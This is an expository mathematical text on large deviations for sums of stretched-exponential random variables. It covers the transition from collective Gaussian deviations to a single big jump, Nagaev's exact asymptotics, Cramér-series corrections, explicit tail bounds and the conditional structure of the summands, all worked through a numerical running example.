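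At the critical point, both minima of the leading-order rate function are equally deep, so it does not determine what happens there. In the power-law case, Armendáriz and colleagues find a narrow range of totals in which a condensed site is present with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Smaller terms in the total also determine the outcome for stretched exponentials.

### When a jump is only the second-best option

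A nonzero jump becomes a *local* minimum of the cost before it becomes the global one. In the range between, a slightly larger or smaller jump would be more expensive, but having no jump at all is cheaper still. This range begins where the cost curve first has a horizontal point of inflection, which happens at

z_l = (α(1−α)·qσ²n)^{1/(2−α)}, x_l = (2−α)/(1−α) · z_l.

(Smith's paper prints the formula with 3 − α in place of 2 − α, but its numerical value for the running example fits 2 − α.) With n = 100, the range starts at x = 624, or 5.7 standard deviations, where the jump is 208. It ends at x_c = 786. In general, x_l is 2(α/2)^{1/(2−α)} times x_c, so the range covers the last 39% of the distance to the critical point for α = 0.25, but only the last 3% for α = 0.9.

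At x = 700, a jump of 400 contributes √400 = 20 nats to the negative log-probability, and the remaining 300, spread over the other variables, contributes 300²/24,000 = 3.75 nats. The total is 23.75 nats, slightly less than for a jump of 350 or 450. The collective deviation gives 700²/24,000 ≈ 20.4 nats, so at leading order it is about 28 times as likely as the jump of 400. Between these two minima, the total peaks at 25 nats, at a jump of 100.

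Ercolani and colleagues show that this structure does not require an exact power law in the exponent. They define two critical sequences for integer-valued summands whose negative log-probability is a suitably regular concave function. The rate function gains its second minimum at the lower sequence, and that minimum becomes the deeper of the two at the upper one.

The collective deviation, z = 0, remains a local minimum of the negative log-probability for every x, including above x_c, because a small jump always lowers the probability. The peak between the two minima also remains. In the running example at x_c, the peak is at a jump of about 70 and is 4 nats higher than either minimum. This height difference grows in proportion to the other negative log-probabilities, reaching 86 nats at n = 1,000,000, so jumps of intermediate size become extremely rare. Biskup and colleagues prove a similar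 gap in their model, where droplets of intermediate size are absent with a probability that tends to 1.

The peak has no further consequence for independent draws, because each sample is drawn afresh without passing through intermediate states. It can matter a great deal in a system that changes gradually. For example, a vapor may hold too many particles for a long time before a droplet forms, and Biskup and colleagues suggest that the peak acts as the barrier to forming the droplet.

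### The transition moves outward as n grows

The critical deviation is a fixed multiple of the deviation at which the separate negative log-probabilities of many small deviations and one big jump are equal. Measured in standard deviations of the sum, both deviations grow like n^{α/(2(2−α))}. The negative log-probability at the transition is half the square of the critical deviation in these units, so in nats it grows like n^{α/(2−α)}. For the running example, the exponents are 1/6 and 1/3.

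| n | x_c | Standard deviations of the sum | Cost in nats | Rise per summand just below x_c, in units of σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 786 | 7.2 | 25.8 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 16,939 | 15.5 | 119.5 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 364,932 | 33.3 | 554.9 | 0.03 |

As n grows, the transition moves outward faster for lighter tails. When n increases by a factor of a million, the transition's distance from the mean, in standard deviations, grows by a factor of 2.7 for α = 0.25 and 285 for α = 0.9.

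The quadratic approximation is accurate only for small shifts. The shift required at the transition shrinks as n grows (last column), so the approximation becomes reliable there for large n. At n = 100 the required shift is 0.72σ, which is not small. Smith finds that near x_c the leading-order formula can miss the true probability by several orders of magnitude, even for n in the thousands.

### How the proof works

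Brosset and colleagues split the event Sₙ ≥ x according to the number m of summands above x^{1−α}. The probability is then a sum over m, and each term needs its own estimate.

When no summand exceeds the cut, the probability of a large sum follows from the *Gärtner–Ellis theorem*, which extends Cramér's theorem to random quantities whose distribution changes with n. The theorem requires the logarithm of the moment generating function, suitably rescaled, to converge to a smooth function Λ(u). The rate function at t is then the maximum of ut − Λ(u) over u. Here the exponent in the moment generating function is ux/n times a summand. The cut keeps this exponent bounded, so the second-order expansion from the previous section applies and gives Λ(u) = u²σ²/2. The maximum is t²/(2σ²), so the small summands total at least tx with probability exp(−t²x²/(2nσ²)), to leading order in the exponent.

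**One summand above the cut.** The large summand and the sum of the others are independent, and the rate function of each is known. The *contraction principle* then gives the rate function of their total at x, which is the smallest sum of the two rates among all pairs of values that add up to x. This is the minimum in J(C). The textbook versions of both theorems control both tails together. Brosset and colleagues use one-sided versions because they assume so little about the lower tail.

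When m ≥ 2 summands exceed the cut, the proof divides the possible splits between large and small summands into finitely many slices and bounds the probability of each slice. Each additional large summand lowers the bound by a factor larger than the number of ways to choose it, so the terms with m ≥ 2 together have a decay rate no smaller than J(C).

On a logarithmic scale, a finite sum of exponentially small terms equals its largest term to leading order. Combining the three estimates proves both the transition theorem and the Gaussian theorem.

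On the logarithmic scale, the term with m summands above the cut has the same limiting decay rate as the term with one, for every fixed m ≥ 1. This is because a second summand barely above x^{1−α} adds only about q·x^{α(1−α)} to the negative log-probability, which is negligible next to x^α. The theorem therefore gives the right probability at this scale but does not determine how many summands exceed the cut in a typical large sum, which is a question about conditional distributions.

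### Changing, dependent and vector-valued summands

*Large deviation results for triangular arrays of semiexponential random variables* (Klein, Lagnoux and Petit, 2020) extends all three theorems to *triangular arrays*, in which the distribution of the summands may change with n. At the crossover scale, the variance must converge to σ², a slightly higher moment must not grow too fast, and the tail needs the stretched-exponential form only for values between about x^{1−α} and x. The tail much further out does not affect a deviation of size x. Such arrays occur in the analysis of hashing with linear probing, a method of storing records in a table. They also occur when the summands have a cap that rises with n. The cap limits the size of a single jump, and Klein and colleagues obtain several other rate functions in this case, some of them not convex.

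The terms need not be independent either. *Dynamical phase transition for a logarithm observable in chaotic systems* (Defaveri and Smith, 2026) studies sequences in which each value determines the next. In its main example, a number x between 0 and 1 is doubled at every step and the integer part dropped, and the paper considers the sum of −ln x over N steps. A single term has an exponential tail. But if x falls to a tiny value ε, it needs about log₂(1/ε) doublings to recover, and the terms along the way add up to about (ln ε)²/(2 ln 2). The probability of such a fall is proportional to ε, so an excess of a has probability of about exp(−√(2 ln 2 · a)), and the correlations turn the exponential tail into a stretched exponential with α = 1/2.

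Up to constants, the rate function is the same as for independent summands, with its corner at the scale N^{2/3}. A run of about N^{1/3} consecutive terms plays the role of the single jump. The derivation is not rigorous. In simulations with N between 200 and 1,600, the curves are still far from the limit, but theory and simulation agree closely once Defaveri and Smith add the next-order corrections.

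For sums of random vectors, no one has yet derived the rate function at the crossover scale n^{1/(2−α)}. Gantert and colleagues determine how fast the probability decays for deviations well below and well above this scale. At the scale itself, a deviation could combine a collective shift with several jumps in different directions.

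## Exact probabilities and how large the number of summands must be

The rate functions above give only the leading term of the logarithm of the probability. In the running example with n = 1,000,000, this term has magnitude 555 nats at the critical deviation x_c, and a one per cent error in it changes the probability by a factor of about 250. To get the probability itself, we need exact asymptotics, which depend on more features of the distribution than σ², q and α.

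### Nagaev's five ranges

A. V. Nagaev's theorems give exact asymptotics for sums of stretched-exponential variables. Ercolani and colleagues rederive them for positive integer summands with P(X = k) = c·exp(−k^α). In this case, the theorems give the probability that the sum exceeds its mean by exactly x. For summands with a density, as in the running example, formulas of the same form give the density of the sum.

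In the table, cost(z) = z^α + (x − z)²/(2nσ²) is the previous section's cost of a combined deviation, z is the best nonzero jump, and δ is any small fixed number. The text below explains the table's two corrections, K and R.

| Excess x | Probability that the sum exceeds its mean by exactly x |
|---|---|
| √n ≪ x ≤ (1 − δ)·x_c | (2πnσ²)^{−1/2} · exp(−x²/(2nσ²) + K(x)) |
| x close to x_c | the expression above plus the expression below |
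| (1 + δ)·x_c ≤ x ≪ n^{1/(2−2α)} | n·c·R · exp(−cost(z) + K(x − z)) |
| x of order n^{1/(2−2α)} | n·c · exp(−cost(z)) |
| x ≫ n^{1/(2−2α)} | n·c · exp(−x^α), which is n·P(X = x) |

(In the third row, z minimizes the cost with K included. Nagaev's first formula for the fourth row was not the final one, and he replaced it in an erratum.)

The factor R accounts for the size of the large summand, which varies around z. Sizes slightly above or below z also contribute, and they contribute more when the cost curve is flat near its minimum. Adding them up gives

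R = (1 − α(1−α)·nσ²·z^{α−2})^{−1/2}.

At x_c this equals (1 − α/2)^{−1/2}, or 1.15 for α = 1/2, and it tends to 1 as x grows.

The factors in front of the exponentials matter much more. At x_c the two exponents are equal if we ignore K. But the collective term has a factor of order n^{−1/2}, because the sum spreads its probability over about √n values. The jump term has a factor of n, because any of the n summands can make the jump. The jump contribution is therefore larger by a factor of order n^{3/2}. In the running example with n = 100, it is about 7,900 times larger.

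### Corrections to the Gaussian formula

The cost x²/(2nσ²) came from reweighting each summand slightly and expanding the resulting KL divergence to second order. Carrying the expansion further gives the *Cramér series*,

K(x) = (x³/n²)·(λ₀ + λ₁·x/n + λ₂·x²/n² + …).

Its coefficients depend on the *cumulants* of a summand, which are combinations of its moments. The first coefficient is λ₀ = κ₃/(6σ⁶), where κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean. If the summands are skewed towards large positive values, λ₀ is positive and large sums are more likely than the Gaussian formula predicts. For symmetric summands, λ₀ is zero and λ₁ = κ₄/(24σ⁸), where κ₄ = E[X⁴] − 3σ⁴.

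The number of terms needed depends on α. The cubic term x³/n² is negligible as long as x ≪ n^{2/3}. The collective range extends up to the scale n^{1/(2−α)}, which reaches n^{2/3} at α = 1/2. Below α = 1/2, the cubic term therefore vanishes throughout the range as n grows. Above it, the term grows like a power of n near x_c, so the Gaussian formula is wrong there by a factor that grows like a stretched exponential in n. For symmetric summands, the first correction is x⁴/n³, which is negligible for x ≪ n^{3/4}, and the threshold becomes α = 2/3. Smith gives both thresholds and a general rule that all powers of x up to the integer part of (2−α)/(1−α) must be kept, counting the Gaussian term as the second power. The last power needed is the third for α = 1/2, the fifth for α = 3/4 and the eleventh for α = 0.9.

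Exactly at a threshold, the correction stays constant as n grows. For example, positive summands with density ½·exp(−√x) have mean 6, variance 84 and κ₃ = 3,312, and the cubic term at x_c is 22 nats for every n. The leading term of the log-probability grows in magnitude like n^{1/3}, so the Gaussian formula still gives the log-probability correctly to leading order. But just below x_c it underestimates the probability itself by a factor of billions, however many summands there are.

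The series expands a rate function that Cramér's theorem would supply only if the moment generating function were finite, so it needs a separate justification. Smith gives one by cutting the density off at a high level L and applying Cramér's theorem to the truncated summands. In a collective deviation no summand comes near L, so the cut should hardly change the probability, and as L grows the cumulants of the truncated summands converge to the original ones. The resulting series is only *asymptotic*. Its terms shrink at first and later grow without limit, so one has to stop early.

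Ercolani and colleagues prove the result by a different method, obtaining both the collective and the jump contribution from a single integral. The probability that the sum equals m is the coefficient of z^m in G(z)ⁿ, where G(z) is the sum of P(X = k)·z^k over all k. Cauchy's formula expresses this coefficient as an integral around a circle of radius at most 1. The series for G diverges outside the unit circle, but G itself extends to the whole complex plane except for a cut along the real axis from 1 to infinity. One can therefore enlarge the circle slightly beyond radius 1, provided the path also runs along both sides of the cut. The enlarged circle gives the collective contribution, and the two sides of the cut give the jump contribution.

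### A second boundary above the crossover scale

Beyond the crossover scale, a large sum is most likely caused by a single jump, so its probability can be estimated by n·P(X ≥ x). The logarithm of this estimate is correct to leading order, but the ratio of the estimate to the true probability tends to 1 only when x is much larger.

The reason is that the other summands can help. Let S be their total, which is roughly Gaussian with mean 0 and variance nσ². The large summand only has to exceed x − S, so

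P(Sₙ ≥ x) ≈ n·E[P(X ≥ x − S)].

For S much smaller than x, the exponent q·(x − S)^α is close to q·x^α − αq·x^{α−1}·S. A total of S therefore multiplies the tail probability by about exp(αq·x^{α−1}·S). Positive and negative values of S are equally likely, but the gain from a positive value is larger than the loss from the corresponding negative one. For a Gaussian variable the average of exp(tS) is exp(t²nσ²/2), which gives

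P(Sₙ ≥ x) ≈ n·P(X ≥ x) · exp(½·nσ²·α²q²·x^{2α−2}).

The last factor tends to 1 exactly when √n·x^{α−1} tends to 0, that is, when x ≫ n^{1/(2−2α)}. Ercolani and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for the probability of a single value, including the "only if" part.

The boundary is roughly where the other summands' contribution to a large sum is comparable to their ordinary fluctuation, σ√n. That contribution is typically about nσ²·αq·x^{α−1}, which is many times σ√n well below the boundary and much smaller than σ√n well above it.

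| α | Crossover scale | Second boundary | P(Sₙ ≥ an) divided by n·P(X ≥ an), for fixed a > 0 and growing n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | n^{0.53} | n^{0.56} | tends to 1 |
| 0.25 | n^{0.57} | n^{0.67} | tends to 1 |
| 0.5 | n^{0.67} | n | tends to exp(q²σ²/(8a)) |
| 0.75 | n^{0.80} | n² | grows like exp(constant · n^{0.5}) |
| 0.9 | n^{0.91} | n⁵ | grows like exp(constant · n^{0.8}) |

For small α the two boundaries nearly coincide, but as α approaches 1 the second moves to much larger deviations. At α = 1/2 the second boundary is proportional to n, as is the deviation of the sum when the average deviates by a fixed amount. In the running example the correction factor is exp(15n/x). When the average is one standard deviation of a summand above its mean (a ≈ 11), this factor is 3.9 for every n, so adding more summands never makes n·P(X ≥ x) accurate.

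With n = 100, the factor drops below 1.1 only at x = 15,700, which is 144 standard deviations of the sum. The probability of such a sum is about e^(−117), so the simple estimate is accurate to within ten per cent only for events too rare to observe.

The Cramér series also affects the jump range, because the other summands also deviate collectively. Ercolani and colleagues estimate that this correction vanishes once x ≫ n^{1/(3−3α)}. For α up to 1/2, that scale is no larger than the crossover scale. For α = 3/4 it is n^{4/3}, so the size of the jump and the skewness of the remaining summands both matter over a wide range of x.

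Denisov and colleagues give the condition for more general tails. Suppose P(X > x) = p(x)·exp(−R(x)), where p varies no faster than a power of x and R grows roughly like x^α, both in a suitably regular way. For summands of variance 1, n·P(X > x) is then exact for all x above any sequence with

x/R(x) ≫ √n.

With R(x) = q·x^α this is again x ≫ n^{1/(2−2α)}. Their theory separates two requirements. One jump must be more likely than many small shifts, which gives the crossover condition of the earlier sections. The tail must also be *insensitive* to shifts of the size the other summands typically produce, so that P(X > x − √n) and P(X > x) are nearly equal.

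Which requirement is stricter depends on the tail. A power law barely changes under a shift of √n once x ≫ √n, so only the comparison with small shifts matters. For stretched exponentials, insensitivity is always stricter. For tails like exp(−c·(ln x)^β), insensitivity becomes the stricter requirement when β exceeds 2, the lognormal case. Ercolani and colleagues show that, for integer-valued summands with β > 2, the insensitivity boundary √n·(ln n)^{β−1} cannot be lowered.

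For deviations proportional to n, Denisov and colleagues assume only a finite variance, some regularity, and a tail that barely changes when x shifts by √x. The last condition requires α < 1/2, because a shift of √x changes the exponent q·x^α by about αq·x^{α−1/2}, which tends to 0 only in that range.

### How far off the leading formula is

Smith numerically computed the exact distribution of the sum for N = 201 summands with α = 1/2, both for the running example and for its one-sided version. In both cases, the leading-order formula was off by several orders of magnitude near and above x_c. It was too low, including for events with probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰ or more, which large experiments could observe. The big-jump formula n·f(x), where f is the density of one summand, worked well for x above x_c.

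Smith's corrected theory has a formula for each phase. Below x_c, it is the Gaussian density with the Cramér series in the exponent. Above x_c, it is the jump term with n, R and the series for the remaining summands, and near x_c it is the sum of both. R becomes infinite at x_l, the deviation at which a nonzero jump first becomes a local minimum of the cost, so he adds the jump term only from some point between x_l and x_c onwards. With the series kept up to the sixth power, the result agrees closely with the exact distribution at every deviation he plotted.

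In the running example with 201 summands, x_c is 1,252, or 8.1 standard deviations. At that point, the leading formula with the usual Gaussian normalization gives a density of 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁷, the big-jump formula gives 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the corrected theory gives 5.5 × 10⁻¹³. The leading formula is too low by a factor of about 28,000. Most of this factor comes from the ratio of the jump prefactor to the collective one. That ratio is n^{3/2}·c·R·√(2πσ²), or about 22,600 here.

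The next table shows how these corrections change with n. All entries are in nats, at the critical deviation of the running example.

| n | Leading cost | Quartic term of the collective route | Sixth-power term | Log of the prefactor ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25.8 | 24.5 | 31.8 | 9.0 |
| 10,000 | 119.5 | 5.3 | 0.3 | 15.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 554.9 | 1.1 | 0.003 | 22.8 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 5,549 | 0.1 | below 0.001 | 33.2 |

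The quartic term raises the probability and the sixth-power term lowers it. For the collective route at n = 100 and x_c, both are about as large as the leading term, so the series is useless. The series still works for the jump route, because the other summands contribute only 262 and the two terms are 0.3 and 0.04 nats. The quartic term falls like n^{−1/3}, so making it ten times smaller requires a thousand times as many summands. The prefactor ratio grows only like 1.5·ln n, so it matters less relative to the leading term as n increases.

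How large n must be depends on whether one wants the logarithm of the probability or the probability itself. The prefactors amount to a third of the log-probability at n = 100 and about four per cent at n = 1,000,000. Smith notes that earlier studies of such transitions found that the leading-order theory describes them well only from around 100,000 summands. In the running example, n must exceed a billion before the collective probability near x_c is within ten per cent of the Gaussian formula.

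The quartic term matters less at smaller deviations. For n = 4,000, it multiplies the Gaussian density by about 19 at 80% of x_c and by about 2.5 at 60%. Smith compared the corrected series with exact results at such deviations, for n between about 100 and 4,000. As n grows, the ratio to the Gaussian formula slowly approaches 1 for α = 1/2 and moves away from 1 for α = 3/4, as expected from the threshold at α = 2/3.

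Smith attributes the large corrections to the rapid growth of the cumulants, which he expects for any tail heavier than an exponential. His method requires all the cumulants to exist. The logarithmic theorems allow a power-law lower tail, but the higher cumulants can then be infinite, and he leaves that case open.

### Expanding from the jump side

Bassanoni and Hamdi start from the opposite end. They fix n and let x grow, so that the big-jump formula is the starting point and the other summands supply the corrections. For symmetric summands their result is

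density of the sum at x ≈ n·f(x)·G(x)^{n−1}.

The idea behind G is simple for two summands. If one is large and the other has an ordinary size s, the large one has to be x − s, so the density changes by a factor of f(x − s)/f(x). G(x) is the average of this factor over s, expanded in powers of s/x:

G(x) = 1 + d₂(x)·E[X²]/x² + d₄(x)·E[X⁴]/x⁴ + …

The coefficients d₂, d₄ and so on depend only on α, q and x. With more summands, each of the n − 1 ordinary summands contributes the same factor. For the running example, the second-moment term is 15/x + 15/x^{3/2}. Raising 1 + 15/x to the power n − 1 gives almost exactly the factor exp(15n/x) found above.

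This series also diverges eventually, because it relies on s being smaller than x, while the moments average over all s and the high moments give great weight to values beyond x. Bassanoni and Hamdi therefore stop at the smallest term for each x. As x grows, they can keep more terms before the terms start to grow. They also need more terms as α approaches 1, because the big-jump formula then becomes accurate more slowly.

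They tested the formula numerically for n = 30 and α = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. For α = 0.4, using a fixed high order made the formula inaccurate at moderate x, which the truncation rule prevents. With the rule, the formula agreed closely with the numerical distribution for all three exponents, well into the region between the Gaussian and big-jump regimes.

The derivation drops terms that couple two or more ordinary summands. For fixed n, these terms become relatively small as x grows. At the crossover scale, however, n grows with x, and the first dropped term contributes to the exponent at the same order in n as the leading term. The expansion therefore reproduces the rate function only for deviations well above the transition. The following table shows the effect in the running example with n = 100. Each entry is a factor that multiplies n·f(x).

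| x | Standard deviations of the sum | exp(15n/x) | Bassanoni and Hamdi, up to the fourth moment | Smith's jump formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 786 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 15 |
| 1,095 | 10 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| 2,191 | 20 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 91 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The formulas agree to within a factor of 1.4 from ten standard deviations onward. At the critical deviation they differ by a factor of about two, which is small compared with the factor of thousands between them and the leading-order formula.

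An expansion at fixed n can also be used for sums with a random number of terms. Bassanoni and Hamdi apply it to a particle that jumps at random times by averaging n·G(x)^{n−1} over the number of jumps. If that number has a Poisson distribution with mean t, the average is t·exp(t·(G(x) − 1)). The leading factor n thus becomes the expected number of jumps, t. Simulations of such a particle agree with the truncated series.

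### Bounds that hold for every n

All the formulas so far are approximations, and none of them comes with a guaranteed error at a given n. Inequalities do give guarantees, though usually with worse constants. The standard ones are named after Fuk and Nagaev. *Precise large deviations for dependent subexponential variables* (2020) quotes a version for independent mean-zero summands with a finite p-th absolute moment, p ≥ 2:

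P(Sₙ > x) ≤ C·n·E[|X|^p]/x^p + exp(−D·x²/(nσ²)),

where C and D depend only on p. The second term is Gaussian. The first has the form of n times a bound on the tail of one summand, so it stands for the jump. For stretched exponentials one may choose any p, but for each fixed p the bound falls only like a power of x.

A cap y on the largest summand gives a more flexible version. As in the truncation argument for the collective cost, one bounds separately the probability that some summand exceeds y and the probability of a large sum without such a summand. Berger and colleagues derive a bound on the second part from Nagaev's 1979 survey:

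P(Sₙ ≥ x, no summand above y) ≤ e^{x/y} · (1 + xy/(nσ²(y)))^{−x/y},

where σ²(y) is the average of X² over values up to y in size. Reaching x with summands no larger than y takes at least x/y of them, and the bound contains one small factor for each. In the running example at 20 standard deviations (x = 2,191, n = 100), a cap of about 500 makes the two parts similar in size. The resulting bound corresponds to a cost of between 14 and 15 nats, while the asymptotic formulas put the true cost at about 38. The inequality uses only the variance and the cap, so it has to allow for distributions with far more probability just below the cap than a stretched exponential has.

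Explicit constants can also make a bound much weaker. *Exact Moderate and Large Deviations for Linear Processes* (2011) restates another of Nagaev's inequalities with every constant written out. In its simplest case the Gaussian term is exp(−x²/(8e²·B²)), where B² is at most nσ² for capped summands. The coefficient in the exponent is about 1/59 instead of 1/2. At 20 standard deviations, this term alone prevents the inequality from guaranteeing a negative log-probability above 6.8 nats.

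Bounds that use the stretched-exponential tail itself do better for large x. *Some deviation inequalities for sums of negatively associated random variables* (2020) assumes that the total of E[X²·exp(|X|^α)] over all summands is at most some number Kₙ ≥ 1. The probability that the running sum ever reaches x within n steps is then at most

- 4·exp(−x²/(8Kₙ)) for x up to 2·Kₙ^{1/(2−α)},
- 4·exp(−x^α/2^{α+1}) beyond that.

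For identically distributed summands, Kₙ is proportional to n, so the bound changes form at the crossover scale. The bound also holds for dependent summands if they are negatively associated, so that large values of some tend to go with small values of others.

Bakhshizadeh and colleagues get closer to the right constants. Their theorem completes the truncation argument behind the collective cost. It needs only an upper bound on the tail, P(X > t) ≤ exp(−q·t^α) for all t > 0, and leaves a number β between 0 and 1 free. Let c be an upper bound on the weighted second moment of a truncated summand from that argument, and set x_m = (βcqn)^{1/(2−α)}. Then P(Sₙ > x) is at most

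- exp(−x²/(2nc)) + n·exp(−q·x_m^α) for x below x_m,
- exp(−κβq·x^α) + n·exp(−q·x^α) for x above x_m, where κ = 1 − ½·(x_m/x)^{2−α}.

The factor κ rises from 1/2 at x_m towards 1. For large n, one can choose β close to 1 and c close to σ², which recovers the leading-order exponents for both many small deviations and one big jump outside the transition region.

At n = 100, choosing β involves a trade-off because c grows quickly as β approaches 1. The theorem also works with the exact tail in place of exp(−q·t^α), and numerical integration then gives c ≈ 224 for β = 0.7 in the running example at 20 standard deviations. The resulting lower bound is about 28 nats, roughly twice what the Fuk–Nagaev bound with a cap gives but still 10 nats below the asymptotic estimate.

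Bakhshizadeh and colleagues also give a closed formula for c that needs no integration. With q = 0.768, the tail of the running example satisfies their condition for all t. For β = 1/2, the formula gives c ≈ 1,800, compared with about 150 from integration, and the guaranteed number of nats falls to 12.

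## What the summands look like when the sum is large

When the sum of n variables lies x above its mean, the average of the summands lies x/n above its mean, whether the excess came from many small shifts or one jump. To tell these cases apart, we can look at the *conditional distribution* of the summands, which is their joint distribution among only those samples whose total is that large.

### Below the crossover: an almost ordinary sample

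The *Gibbs conditioning principle* describes light-tailed summands when their sum is large. As *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations* (Armendáriz and Loulakis, 2009) summarizes it, the summands become independent in the limit, and each follows a modified distribution under which the observed total is typical. For stretched exponentials in the collective range, the modification is the truncated reweighting by exp(λy) that gives the collective cost, with λ = x/(nσ²).

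This change is hard to see in any one summand. In the running example with n = 1,000,000 and x at half the critical deviation x_c, λ is 0.0015, so a value one standard deviation above the mean becomes less than two per cent more likely.

The largest summand barely changes either. In an ordinary sample it is of order (ln n/q)^{1/α}, a power of ln n, while λ shrinks like a power of n. Their product tends to 0, so the factor exp(λy) tends to 1 even at the largest summand. For integer-valued summands with a given total, Armendáriz and colleagues prove that the largest has the same limiting distribution as in an unconditioned sample, as long as x stays below x_c by a fixed proportion. They also show that the excess is spread evenly. If one adds the summands in order, the running total follows a straight line, with the fluctuations of a random walk fixed at both ends.

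In the running example, the largest of a million ordinary draws has a median of 267. This is 0.15% of an excess of half x_c, and the reweighting makes a value that large about 1.5 times as likely. The case n = 100 is much further from the limiting behavior. The median of the largest draw is then 39, which is 7% of an excess of five standard deviations, and the reweighting makes a value that large about six times as likely.

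### Far above it: remove the largest summand

Armendáriz and Loulakis give a precise statement for subexponential summands. Condition on Sₙ > x and set the largest summand aside. The joint distribution of the n − 1 others and the largest then approaches that of

- n − 1 independent draws from the original distribution, and
- one more independent draw, conditioned to exceed x.

The convergence is in *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. So in the limit, no statistical test can distinguish the n − 1 remaining values from an ordinary sample, even if it uses all of them at once. The second-largest summand behaves like the largest value in an ordinary sample, the third-largest like its second-largest, and so on.

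The second proof compares how ordinary samples are reweighted by conditioning on Sₙ > x and by planting one summand above x at a random position. Conditioning gives every sample with Sₙ > x the weight 1/P(Sₙ > x). Planting gives a sample with N summands above x the weight N/(n·P(X > x)). The two weights are nearly equal if n·P(X > x) is an accurate estimate of P(Sₙ > x) and almost every sample with Sₙ > x has exactly one summand above x.

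For stretched exponentials, this requires x ≫ n^{1/(2−2α)}, the second boundary of the previous section. In the running example with n = 100, treating the total of the other summands as Gaussian, we estimate that only about 37% of sums above x contain a summand above x when x is 20 standard deviations, and 79% when x is 144 standard deviations. If the average exceeds its mean by one standard deviation of a summand, the proportion tends to about 18% as n grows, because x and the second boundary both grow in proportion to n when α = 1/2.

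In most of the other cases one summand still dominates, but it falls slightly short of x and the others make up the difference. Whether this counts as "one big jump" depends on the definition. *Large Deviations Of Sums Mainly Due To Just One Summand* (Pinelis, 2021) strictly defines the phrase to mean that, given Sₙ > x, exactly one summand exceeds x with probability close to 1, while the other summands and their total are all negligible compared with x. The paper proves this for symmetric power laws with infinite variance. For stretched exponentials between the crossover scale and the second boundary, the statement is false, but it becomes true if the large summand only has to exceed (1 − δ)x for a small fixed δ.

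The distribution of the largest summand depends on what we know about the total. If we know only that the total exceeds x, where x is far beyond the second boundary, the largest summand exceeds x by an exponentially distributed amount with mean about x^{1−α}/(αq). If we know that the total equals x, the largest summand is x minus the sum of the others, so it varies on both sides of x with standard deviation σ√n. Armendáriz and Loulakis also cover the intermediate case, where we know only that the total lies in a window much wider than √n but much narrower than x^{1−α}. The largest summand is then uniformly distributed over that window, provided the tail is regular enough.

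### In between: a shift that only the total reveals

Armendáriz and colleagues show that when the total is known and lies between x_c and the second boundary, the largest summand has Gaussian fluctuations around the optimal jump z. The fluctuations have standard deviation R·σ√n, with R as in the previous section.

At ten standard deviations in the running example, the other 99 summands supply about 201 of the total. Each rises by about 2 on average, less than a fifth of its own standard deviation, so a handful of them looks like an ordinary sample. But their sum is 1.8 standard deviations above its mean, and a test on the sum would often detect the shift. As n grows, the shift per summand tends to zero everywhere above the crossover scale, but a test on the sum can detect it up to the second boundary.

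### Near the crossover: either picture

Close to x_c, some samples with the same total contain a jump and others don't. The ratio of the jump term to the collective term in Smith's formula gives the odds. Because the jump term has the larger prefactor, even odds occur somewhat below x_c. For α < 1/2, Armendáriz and colleagues locate the range in which both pictures keep a positive probability at

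x = x_c − (nσ²/z_c)·(1.5·ln n + γ), with γ bounded.

For larger α, the first few terms of the Cramér series shift this range as well.

In the running example with n = 1,000,000, Smith's terms give a 50% probability of a jump at about x = 354,000, three per cent below x_c. The probability rises from 10% to 90% as x increases by about 2,300, a fifth of a standard deviation of the sum. This small increase therefore makes it likely that one summand is about 228,000, roughly a hundred times the increase, and that the others together are smaller by nearly as much.

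With n = 100 the division is not this clean. At x = 624, where Smith's jump formula breaks down, the prefactor already outweighs the difference in exponents.

Armendáriz and colleagues simulated a zero-range process with α = 0.4, 1,024 sites and 1,360 particles, about 498 more than the critical density allows, and found both behaviors. In some of the four snapshots, the particles are spread evenly over all sites. In the others, one site holds roughly three quarters of the excess, as the theory predicts for this α.

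### The largest summand's share

These results suggest using the largest summand's share of the excess x as a diagnostic, that is, its deviation from its mean divided by x. The table gives the limit of this share as n grows.

| Excess x | Largest summand's share |
|---|---|
| √n ≪ x, and below x_c by a fixed proportion | 0 |
| In the narrow range near x_c where both pictures occur | 0 or 2(1−α)/(2−α) |
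| Above x_c, of order n^{1/(2−α)} | z/x, which rises from 2(1−α)/(2−α) towards 1 |
| x ≫ n^{1/(2−α)} | 1 |

In the running example with n = 100, the predicted share is 0.82 at ten standard deviations and 0.94 at twenty.

For stretched exponentials with α > 2/3, a threshold of half the excess would miss real jumps just above the transition, because the jump's share of the excess at x_c is below one half. One half may seem a natural threshold because at most one of several nonnegative contributions can exceed half of their total. *Condensation for random variables conditioned by the value of their sum* (2018) uses it for power laws, where values above half the excess come mainly from the largest summand, and values between the ordinary ones and half the excess come mainly from the second-largest.

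After a single jump, the second-largest summand should be about as large as the maximum of an ordinary sample, which is around 40 in the running example with n = 100. If it is far larger, several summands may have jumped, which happens when one of the earlier assumptions fails.

### Several coordinates, several jumps

Let each summand be a vector with k coordinates, and ask for the probability that the sum exceeds a threshold in every coordinate. One summand may be large in only some of them. Gantert and colleagues describe the tail of a summand Y by a function J with

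P(Y ≥ x·t) ≈ exp(−x^α·J(t)),

where t is a vector of thresholds and the inequality holds in each coordinate. For x ≫ n^{1/(2−α)}, and with lower tails no heavier than stretched exponential, the sum exceeds x·t with probability exp(−x^α·I(t)) at logarithmic scale. The rate function is

I(t) = min [J(t₁) + … + J(t_k)], over all nonnegative vectors with t₁ + … + t_k = t.

Each nonzero t_r stands for one large summand, so at most k jumps are needed.

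This follows by extending the argument against two jumps in one dimension. If we fix the directions of any number of jumps and vary only their sizes, the negative log-probability is concave in the sizes, so it is lowest at a corner of the set of sizes that produce the required total. At a corner, the jumps of nonzero size have linearly independent directions, so in k dimensions there are at most k of them.

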